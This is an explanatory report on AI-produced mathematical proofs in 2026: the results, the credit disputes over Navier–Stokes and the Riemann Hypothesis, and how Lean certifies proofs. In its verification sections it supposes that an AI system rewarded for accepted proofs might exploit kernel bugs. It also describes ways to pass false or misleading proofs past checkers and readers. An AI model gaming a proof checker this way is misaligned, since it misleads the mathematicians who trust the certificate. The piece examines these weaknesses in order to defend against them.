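In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. A row of 100 points, each one unit from the next, has 99 such pairs, and a 10-by-10 grid with the same spacing has 180. A finer grid has more. If neighbouring points are 1/5 of a unit apart, each point is one unit from the points five steps along the grid, and also from those three steps one way and four steps the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point away from the edges is then one unit from 12 others instead of four.

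With well-chosen spacings, the number of partners keeps growing as the grid gets larger, but very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More precisely, he conjectured that for any ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. Disproving this requires a fixed ε > 0 and arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1+ε) such pairs.

In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture from a collection of Erdős problems that OpenAI was testing it on. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company's statement that the model "produced a proof resolving the open problem". The newsletter Understanding AI describes it as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the disproof soon led to further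 work.

Mathematicians had reason to be wary of such announcements. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a manager at OpenAI, wrongly claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains. Bloom replied to Weil that "open" on his site only means that he doesn't know of a solution.

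### Results over the summer

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that send each point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near a given point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first.

Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 19 July that this conjecture was false. His colleague Akhil Mathew had suggested the problem, and Claude Fable 5 worked on it during the football World Cup final, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The disproof is a counterexample made up of formulas that others can check by calculation, and several independent mathematicians have verified it. In August Alpöge posted a hundred-page proof that the six-dimensional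 sphere has a complex structure, meaning that it can be covered by complex-number coordinates that fit together consistently.

OpenAI published its ten advances around the start of August. They include a result on soficity, a question in group theory about whether finite shuffles can approximate every infinite group. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio complained in Scientific American that the company's publicity had left out two recent papers showing that people were already making progress on the problem. But he thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit in the paper itself. The earlier progress matters for judging the AI's contribution, because finishing an approach that is already working is easier than finding a new one.

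Most of the summer's AI proofs came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Google also reported advances in AI mathematics (Axios, *AI is changing math*, 2026).

### Navier–Stokes

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for each. By 2026 mathematicians had solved one. Another concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid, treated as continuous rather than as a collection of molecules. The question is whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, tends to smooth out the motion, and ten years ago few mathematicians expected a singularity.

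The official problem has four versions, and a proof of any one wins the prize. Versions A and B require a proof that the flow always stays smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. Versions C and D require a proof that the flow can break down, and the solver may add a smoothly varying outside force. OpenAI's system proved C and D. It started with a fluid at rest and constructed a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite.

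Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had pioneered this approach. They combined infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved flow, into one that developed a singularity. The force needed for each layer was smooth, but the total force was rough, which the official problem doesn't allow. The remaining step was to build a similar flow with a smooth total force. Quanta Magazine reports that Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem statement, called the two men the heroes of the story.

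OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found its proof:

1. On 1 September OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set agents running on a new internal model to work on all the open ones, along with some easier problems.
2. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Researchers divided them into groups and gave different groups different versions of each problem.
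3. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. This proof needed no outside force.
4. The researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result.
5. After some time, the researchers used Codex to collect the best insights from each group and passed them to the others. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.
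6. One group, with about 10,000 agents working at once, reached a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion of the 300 billion output tokens generated for all the problems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the cost at several million dollars. If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, their combined running time would have been about a century.

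OpenAI's account mentions no mathematical ideas from its staff, but they chose the problems, noticed that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes more promising, and concentrated resources there. Agents handled research decisions like these badly in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues.

The proof has a Lean version, which gives mathematicians confidence in it, but a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

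### The dispute over credit

The rumours concerned Alpöge and Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They were working together in a personal capacity, with help from several AI models, including OpenAI's. They had extended the Spanish pair's method to smooth forces and used it to find a singularity in the Euler equations. By 22 August they had checked the proof in Lean. They believed they also had a proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, but they hadn't solved Navier–Stokes itself.

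They had planned to spend longer making their proofs readable. Buckmaster says they published in a hurry on the night of 7 September because news of their progress had reached OpenAI. OpenAI announced its own result about 12 hours later.

Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI learned of the progress he and Alpöge had made and then used the same method to solve the full problem. He also alleged that Bubeck pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. The pair had been putting their drafts into Codex, and Buckmaster said he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions. He said he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data and wasn't accusing anyone of it.

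Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It also says it offered the pair a joint announcement, and it credits them with the first proof for the Euler equations with an outside force. But it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

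The two Euler proofs are quite different, since OpenAI's needs no outside force. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that the full Navier–Stokes proof does follow a method similar to the pair's. That similarity doesn't settle the dispute, because the method came from published work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which agents with a copy of the internet could have read. OpenAI had also given agents all four versions of the problem, including those that allow a force.

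The rumour helped OpenAI, which says that hearing it prompted the whole effort. News that a famous problem has been solved is useful in itself, since it suggests that an attempt is worth spending millions of dollars on. The dispute matters more for credit than for judging the model's ability, because even if the model had learned from the pair's drafts, it would still have had to get from the Euler equations to the Navier–Stokes equations.

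The dispute also affects how researchers will use AI. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) asks whether researchers can safely use a lab's tools for unpublished work when the lab may be trying to solve the same problem. More than 8,000 mathematicians signed a joint statement criticising OpenAI for announcing its result before there was time to write it up properly and cite earlier work. The tension led to the creation of an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI).

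### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems during an internal evaluation and published the results it judged significant. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. They include claims about three well-known problems:

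- **The Unique Games Conjecture.** The model claims to prove this conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a good approximate answer is extremely hard to compute.
- **The free group factor problem.** This question dates from the 1940s. It asks whether certain infinite algebras, built from free groups with different numbers of generators, are really the same algebra.
- **A weaker form of the Riemann Hypothesis.** The hypothesis places certain zeros of a function on the line where the real part is 1/2. The model claims to prove that none has a real part above 7/8.

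These results took much less computing power than Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says they each took, on average, about as much as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. This average is per result, so it may leave out the computing power used on problems the model failed to solve.

OpenAI published 700 AI-produced mathematical works, and about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The company describes the collection as raw research data and warns that results without a Lean proof may contain mistakes. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of them to be correct or repairable.

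The results also vary in importance. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, said the manuscripts' publication marked the start of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the problems itself. These problems were very specific or went against what experts believed, and the mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the manuscripts are some evidence that AI can choose research questions as well as answer them. That evidence would be stronger if experts found more of the chosen questions interesting.

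### Kakeya, the Exponential Time Hypothesis and Yang–Mills

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. Outside experts had criticised the company for releasing hundreds of papers at once, so this time it asked other researchers to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to understand some of the results. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI won't seek academic credit. Group members will get credit for their explanations, and must make sure the model's output credits the earlier work it draws on.

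The first result is a claimed proof by OpenAI's model of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture describes how waves become smoother when averaged over time. The claimed proof covers every dimension and, if correct, would also prove the Kakeya conjecture.

In 1917, Kakeya asked how small an area a needle needs in order to turn around completely. The area can be as small as you like. The modern conjecture is that a set in n-dimensional space containing a needle in every direction must have dimension n, even if its volume is zero. Mathematicians had proved this only for dimensions up to three. OpenAI published the model's proof.

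The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. The standard example is 3-SAT, in which each of n variables is true or false. A formula combines the variables in clauses of three, and the task is to find out whether any choice of values makes the whole formula true. With 100 variables there are about 1.27 × 10^30 combinations. Good algorithms avoid trying them all, and one that took 1.31^n steps would need only about 5 × 10^11. But according to the hypothesis, the number of steps in the worst case must grow at least as fast as c^n for some fixed c above 1.

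OpenAI says its model found an algorithm that beats c^n for every such c. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the algorithm also counts all the solutions rather than only determining whether one exists. The model found the disproof on 16 October and had a Lean version a day later, according to Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026). Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis, are reviewing the disproof with Ryan Williams of MIT.

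If the result is correct, researchers will have to revisit hundreds of papers that rely on the hypothesis. But hard problems wouldn't necessarily become easy. A running time such as 2^(n/log n) eventually falls below c^n for every c above 1, but still grows faster than any polynomial. The disproof would therefore leave open the Millennium problem P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

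The third result covers part of another Millennium problem. Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four known fundamental forces, and physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions. Mathematicians want a proof that the theory exists, meaning that its equations make sense without approximations. They also want a proof of the mass gap, which would show that the theory predicts no massless particles. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof of existence that does not address the mass gap.

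OpenAI gave the proof to five physicists led by David Gross. On 10 November they said they were satisfied and published the Lean version, which is about a million lines long. They have not released the 1,147-page written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. AGMAI had advised AI companies not to give selected people early access to results, partly because this lets a company benefit from their reputations.

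This proof also builds on human work, namely techniques that the physicist Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If AI is mainly good at completing work that humans have started, the mass gap should take it much longer.

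### Navier–Stokes without an outside force

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. OpenAI's singularity depends on a carefully designed outside force, but many mathematicians cared more about whether a fluid could break down without one. The new proof shows that it can, according to Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI*. If the proof is correct, it also covers OpenAI's case, because zero force counts as a smooth force.

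The two published before they had finished editing because they feared others would publish first. Mathematicians still have to examine the proof, and it is not officially recognized as a solution.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

The same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number, with a real part and an imaginary part, and gives another. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every input for which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. For the first trillion whole numbers, the estimate is about 37.6 billion primes, which is off by only 38,262. The hypothesis limits how large this error can get as the numbers grow.

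Anthropic had already tried Claude on the Riemann hypothesis in August. Claude tested 650 ideas that failed, using 60 copies of itself to check them, while people offered little more than encouragement. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but Anthropic reports that, as a useful by-product, it increased the share of zeros proven to have a real part of 1/2. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, saw no way to extend these methods to a proof of the full hypothesis. Scientific American explains that even a proof for 100% of the zeros wouldn't be enough, because a vanishingly small share could still lie elsewhere.

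Claude and Alpöge produced the November proof together in about six weeks. In a four-page note, Alpöge describes how they divided the work. He had been planning for the problem since he was a student, and he steered the research towards Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting.

Stepanov's proof uses the fact that a polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeated ones. For example, (x − 1)³ has a zero of multiplicity three at x = 1. If a polynomial of degree d has a zero of multiplicity m at each of N points, then N is at most d/m, so a higher multiplicity gives a tighter limit for the same degree. To build a polynomial with zeros of high multiplicity, Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers.

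Alpöge needed a substitute for multiplicity, so the proof uses a chain of "theta lifts", transformations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Reports of his note differ slightly on who contributed what. Hindustan Times credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude with working out how long it had to be. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* also credits Claude with the idea for the length. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) credits Claude with the whole chain. The chain's length is about the square root of the size of the sum over primes that the proof must bound, and Alpöge expects this step to astonish mathematicians.

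Claude also did much of the technical work. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," Alpöge wrote. A timeline, which he says Claude compiled, begins with Stepanov's method on 6 October and ends on 16 November with the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a broader version that the proof also covers.

Alpöge's note is the best evidence of who did what, but he admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. His description of them comes from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". He is therefore more reliable about his own choice of direction than about how original Claude's steps were. Anthropic gains if people credit Claude, while Alpöge had a personal reason to claim more of the credit for himself. The announcement came a day after the company's shares began trading. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and said that a cynical explanation of it was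 false.

Claude worked almost alone in August and failed, but in November it worked under the guidance of a mathematician, Alpöge, and they succeeded. Alpöge's direction may have been essential, but Claude may also have improved in between. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement didn't name the version of Claude.

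Alpöge released only a Lean proof, which is 17 million lines long. He had also tried to produce a written version, but it passed 250,000 pages and he considered it unreadable. The next day, two independent groups said they had "full confidence" that the code was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Maynard was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the proof, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. On the day of the announcement, the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

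A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford revealed that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI. Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier but hadn't finished writing it, according to Understanding AI. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, a person could prove the Riemann Hypothesis without AI in 2026, and Alpöge's proof is weaker evidence that AI can do mathematics that people can't. Alpöge's proof would still be strong evidence of AI's speed, because Alpöge and Claude took only about six weeks.

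### How often AI fails

Famous successes are a poor guide to how often AI solves open problems, because labs choose what to announce. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set gives a better idea, because its 68 open problems were chosen regardless of whether a model had solved them. In a run with a fixed budget, GPT-6 Astra solved two, or about 3%. Astra is weaker than the model that solved Navier–Stokes, and the budget limited how long it could try, so a stronger model or a larger budget could lead to more solutions.

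OpenAI's internal evaluation seems to give a higher rate, about 9% (372 families divided by roughly 4,000 problems), but the figures are hard to interpret. The true rate could be higher, because a family can contain answers to several problems and OpenAI left out solutions it didn't consider significant. Any mistakes in the unchecked manuscripts would lower it.

The Millennium problems are harder still. OpenAI's September effort started on all the open ones and produced a solution to one. After the Euler result, the researchers moved agents away from the others, so those didn't get a full attempt. The October manuscripts included no full solution to any of the remaining five, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

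An outside group can avoid selective reporting by choosing the problems itself, as with First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) contains attempts at all ten by the company's model.

Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve in the October evaluation. The company says there are thousands. Mathematicians could then see whether the failures were concentrated in particular fields or mostly involved problems without a promising line of attack. They could also test later models on the same problems, which would measure progress better than another set of successes chosen by a lab.

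## How AI-produced proofs are checked

Some of the AI-produced proofs are far too long for mathematicians to read, so confidence in them depends on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. When Lean accepts a proof, that is very strong evidence that the formal theorem is true, but it doesn't show that an accompanying paper is correct.

### What Lean checks

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof term. Here is a complete example:

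`theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

In Lean, the term `rfl`, which stands for the rule that everything equals itself, proves the statement `2 + 2 = 4`. Lean works out both sides, gets 4 each time and accepts the proof.

A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If `h` is such a function and `a` is a proof of A, then `h a` is a proof of B. A proof term for a hard theorem can contain millions of steps like this.

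People and AI systems usually write high-level instructions, and Lean builds a proof term from them. A part of Lean called the kernel then checks that the term proves the statement. *Lecture 14* (Subramanian, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT course, describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. The proof's author doesn't have to be reliable, because the kernel rejects a term with a faulty step.

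Every proof also depends on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Mathematicians using Lean normally allow three:

- `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.
- `Quot.sound` lets a proof group related objects together and treat them as equal.

Anyone writing a Lean proof can add another axiom, even a false one, or skip a step with the placeholder `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals both by listing the axioms the proof depends on. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guide for people who claim to have proved something, says this list should contain only the three standard axioms.

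Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why the list of axioms matters. After Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Trail of Bits, a security company, replied with a joke version of a few lines, which Lean marked as correct. The joke version used a function for cutting up text that gave one result by its logical definition and another when Lean ran it as compiled code. Together, the two results implied that an empty piece of text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from a contradiction. But the list of axioms contained a fourth entry, which allowed the proof to rely on compiled code, so anyone who ran `#print axioms` would have noticed the problem.

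### True theorems that mislead

Lean's kernel doesn't check whether a statement means what a reader expects. In Mathlib, for example, 1/0 = 0 is true. Ordinary mathematics leaves division by zero undefined, but a function in Lean has to return some value for every input, and Mathlib uses 0. This doesn't cause a contradiction, because rules such as (a/b) × b = a apply only when b isn't zero.

Suppose an AI system proves in Lean that there is a number x for which 1/x = 0. No such number exists in ordinary mathematics, but Mathlib defines 1/0 as 0, so the proof is trivial. Lean correctly accepts it, but a reader who doesn't know the convention will misunderstand the theorem. An AI system could "solve" an open problem in the same way if the formal version accidentally included an exceptional case.

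*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis to Mathlib. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but Mathlib has to assign it a value there, so the statement explicitly excludes that point. It also excludes the negative even numbers, where the function is known to be zero.

Someone can also mislead readers on purpose. The Lean community's guide warns that it is easy to write a complicated statement that isn't the Riemann Hypothesis and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. An author could also redefine the whole numbers so that a theorem looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is about something else.

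### Checking the Riemann Hypothesis proof

On 21 November, a day after Alpöge released his proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. They applied four criteria that Buzzard's blog had set out on 12 November:

1. The formal statement is correct.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement.
4. The proof is valid.

The statement was the easiest part because it was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. Neither Alpöge nor Claude had to write a new one, so neither could have gotten it wrong.

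To compile the code, Lean must process every file without an error. The library has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Dozens of people compiled it and produced the same export, a file containing the raw proof without the instructions that built it.

The communities then had to check that the theorem labelled as the Riemann Hypothesis was Mathlib's version. They wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and uses only Mathlib, so that Alpöge's library couldn't change any definitions in it. Two independent tools, comparator and con-leche, found that the theorem in the library matched the statement in this file.

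Several programs checked the proof itself, using the export. They included Lean's official kernel and checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, given the usual axioms of set theory. Using the export also protected the checkers from any malicious code in the original files.

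Sutherland kept a public log of the checks. The table combines results from HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* with the state of the log on 22 November, as reported in iXBT's *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).

| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| nanoda | Accepted the proof in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| con-leche | Accepted the proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| lean4lean | Accepted all 175,187 modules, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computation steps |
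| Lean's official kernel | Still rechecking the full export |

Sutherland also found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. He tested whether it could be used to prove other statements equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. This test can reveal a mistake in the formal statement, since a subtly wrong version might not have the expected consequences.

The communities listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but in Sutherland's log that kernel's check was still running the next day. Someone else may have finished the check earlier. The discrepancy matters little, because the kernel also checks each proof as the library compiles, and the independent programs had already accepted the whole export.

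The communities certified only the Riemann Hypothesis. Sutherland's comparison covered five theorems, including some about the broader Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. iXBT explains that these theorems cover the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function, but not wider classes.

### What could still be wrong

According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs. Someone might also find a mistake in Mathlib's statement, but it is short and many people have had reason to examine it.

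The checkers themselves have had bugs. In July, Lean's release notes (2026) described a bug that could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, so it didn't affect people who checked untrusted proofs with comparator, as recommended.

A more serious bug emerged days later. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a supposed AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof relied on a mistake in how the kernel handled certain nested definitions. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers fixed it an hour later, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

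According to Lean's notes on the fix (2026), this bug could also let a false proof pass checks made with comparator. The independent checker nanoda didn't have this bug, but Kumar showed that it had a different one, which has since been fixed. Someone could therefore have written a single false proof that passed both programs by exploiting a different bug in each. This weakens the usual argument for independent checkers, which is that two programs are unlikely to contain the same mistake.

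An AI system might find such a proof without anyone intending it to, especially if its training rewarded it for getting proofs accepted. But getting a false proof past all the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof would be much harder than getting one past two. The mathematical guarantees for con-leche and con-ron also make an undetected false proof less likely, though such guarantees don't normally cover faults in the computer that runs the program.

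Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* considers whether it is circular for one computer program to check another's work. It points out that Claude is a statistical model that can produce a plausible but false step, while Lean's kernel applies fixed rules literally. That is a good reason to trust the kernel more than a second copy of Claude, which might accept the same false step.

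### Navier–Stokes in two versions

OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof as a paper and as Lean code, which it said formalised the paper's results. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, a 6 October 2026 study by Hansen's team, found a mismatch between the two and concluded that the Lean code doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct.

One example is Lemma 8.6, an intermediate result that includes an estimate. The Lean code often limits the size of certain functions' derivatives more strictly than the paper does, so Lean has checked fewer cases than the paper claims to cover. The team reports that GPT-6 Astra raised the same concern about this lemma.

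The final theorem in Lean can still be correct. Suppose a lemma in the paper covers every function of a certain kind, but the Lean version covers only those whose derivatives stay below some limit. Whenever the Lean proof uses the lemma, it must also prove that the function meets the limit, or the kernel rejects the proof. The written proof contains no such check, so it might use the lemma for a function whose derivatives exceed the limit, where nobody has shown that the lemma's estimate holds.

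Hansen himself doubts that the problem is fatal. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. That would explain the mismatch but wouldn't show that the written proof is right. A mathematician who wants to learn how a fluid breaks down will read the paper, and could spend months on an argument with a gap.

According to Hansen's team, no general computation can guarantee that a formal proof faithfully translates a text. *Unit* (2026), a paper about a new proof checker, accepts this and suggests making it easier for people to compare the two. Authors would structure the formal proof like a detailed written one, so that each lemma or step in the text has a counterpart in the code. This requires a longer written proof than mathematicians usually produce, but AI systems could do much of the extra writing.

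Alpöge avoided the problem for his Riemann Hypothesis proof by releasing no written version, but this leaves mathematicians without a proof they can read. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, that proof had already passed its checks, but nobody outside the team had yet checked his and Buckmaster's Navier–Stokes proof.

### Proofs that outsiders can't fully check

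More than half of the main results in OpenAI's October manuscripts had no Lean proof. Readers have to check these by hand, and a few experts in each field face hundreds of papers at once. OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts within a day, three of them over a sign error. The real share with mistakes is probably higher than this roughly 2%, because nobody could have read the whole collection in a day.

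Lean would reject a proof that depended on a sign error. OpenAI's models can write Lean proofs quickly, as they did for Navier–Stokes and the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Many results still lack Lean proofs, and one likely reason is that Mathlib doesn't cover every field. To formalise a theorem in a field it doesn't cover, someone first has to write the definitions, and experts then have to confirm that the definitions are right.

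The definitions matter a great deal for the Yang–Mills proof, because a formal statement that a certain physical theory exists has to define what counts as a quantum field theory. That takes much more work than defining the zeta function, and the kernel can't check whether the definition matches what physicists and mathematicians mean. Outsiders can inspect the Lean version but can't compare it with the written proof, which the committee of physicists has kept private.

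The committee said it wanted "to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing anything. This is reasonable, since a flawed proof could waste a lot of readers' time. But the Navier–Stokes mismatch is a reason to want the written proof anyway, because Hansen's team could find it only by comparing the two versions.

At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, many leading mathematicians criticised AI labs for publishing almost impenetrable papers and keeping other results secret, according to Hindustan Times. They said secrecy makes needless errors more likely and can create an illusion of progress. Buzzard told the meeting that the labs were doing only part of the job.

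### Whether a certificate is enough

Many mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, and object that a certificate from Lean doesn't explain this. In interviews recorded before Alpöge's announcement, several said how they would feel if AI proved the Riemann Hypothesis in Lean and nobody could understand the proof. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises their answers.

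Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that a 20-billion-token Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that nobody could read wouldn't count as a proof for him. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said he does mathematics to understand, so he would ask the AI how it had solved the problem. Terence Tao of UCLA pointed out that this situation isn't new. Mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any flat map by checking an enormous number of cases, and they still have no conceptually clear proof.

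The objection is stronger because most mathematicians already believed the Riemann Hypothesis, so the main value of a proof may be the methods it introduces. But certainty is useful too. Ken Ono of the University of Virginia said that hundreds or thousands of papers assume the hypothesis, and a correct proof turns their conditional results into theorems even if no one can follow it.

Leonardo de Moura, who developed Lean, replied that a proof can be a great achievement even if nobody understands it at first. Researchers can divide it up and study one part at a time. A formal proof makes this easier because its code shows exactly which earlier results each theorem uses. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind expects AI to become better than people at both finding and explaining proofs.

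Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto distinguished between proofs that are hard to understand because they are badly explained and proofs so complex that nobody could read them in a lifetime. He thinks many mathematicians would work on the first kind, with AI's help, while the second would change their lives very little.

The Riemann proof may be the first kind. Alpöge has said that the Lean code contains a lot of obvious junk, and that his figure of 250,000 pages for a written version was a joke. HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* reports that Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expects mathematicians to reduce the proof to fewer than 10,000 pages, and perhaps fewer than 1,000. A 1,000-page proof would still be very long, but groups of mathematicians have studied proofs of that size before.

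### The Clay Institute's conditions

The Clay Mathematics Institute doesn't award a Millennium Prize for a Lean certificate alone. A solution normally has to appear in an internationally recognised, peer-reviewed journal, though the institute's board can accept another form of publication if its scientific advisers recommend it, HeadTopics reports. After publication, there is a required two-year wait, and the solution must be generally accepted. The institute can also appoint a committee of experts to examine it.

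The institute has moved the Riemann Hypothesis from its list of unsolved problems to a list of "active" ones. Its president, Martin Bridson, called Alpöge's proof "an announcement of historic significance" but said the institute hadn't decided whether to award Alpöge the prize, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He said the rules came from "a pre-AI era".

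Alpöge's code on a website probably doesn't count as a qualifying publication, so the two-year wait may not have begun. Even if a journal published a readable version early in 2027, the institute couldn't award the prize before early 2029. The wait gives mathematicians time to find mistakes, which matters less for a proof that several programs have already checked. But a readable version would also give mathematicians a chance to understand the proof, which James Maynard says no human fully understands yet.

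## Whether skill at proofs carries over to AI research

An AI system that helps prove the Riemann Hypothesis can do some very hard reasoning. Whether it would also be good at AI research depends on how much that research resembles proving theorems, and people disagree about this even when they agree about the proof.

### The case that it carries over

A hard proof needs a long chain of reasoning that a single mistake can ruin, and it may also need ideas that nobody has combined before. Understanding AI reports that Tao said in March that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann Hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. AI research draws on similar abilities. A researcher working out why a training run keeps failing has to reason through many possible causes, and a better training method can come from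 an idea in another field.

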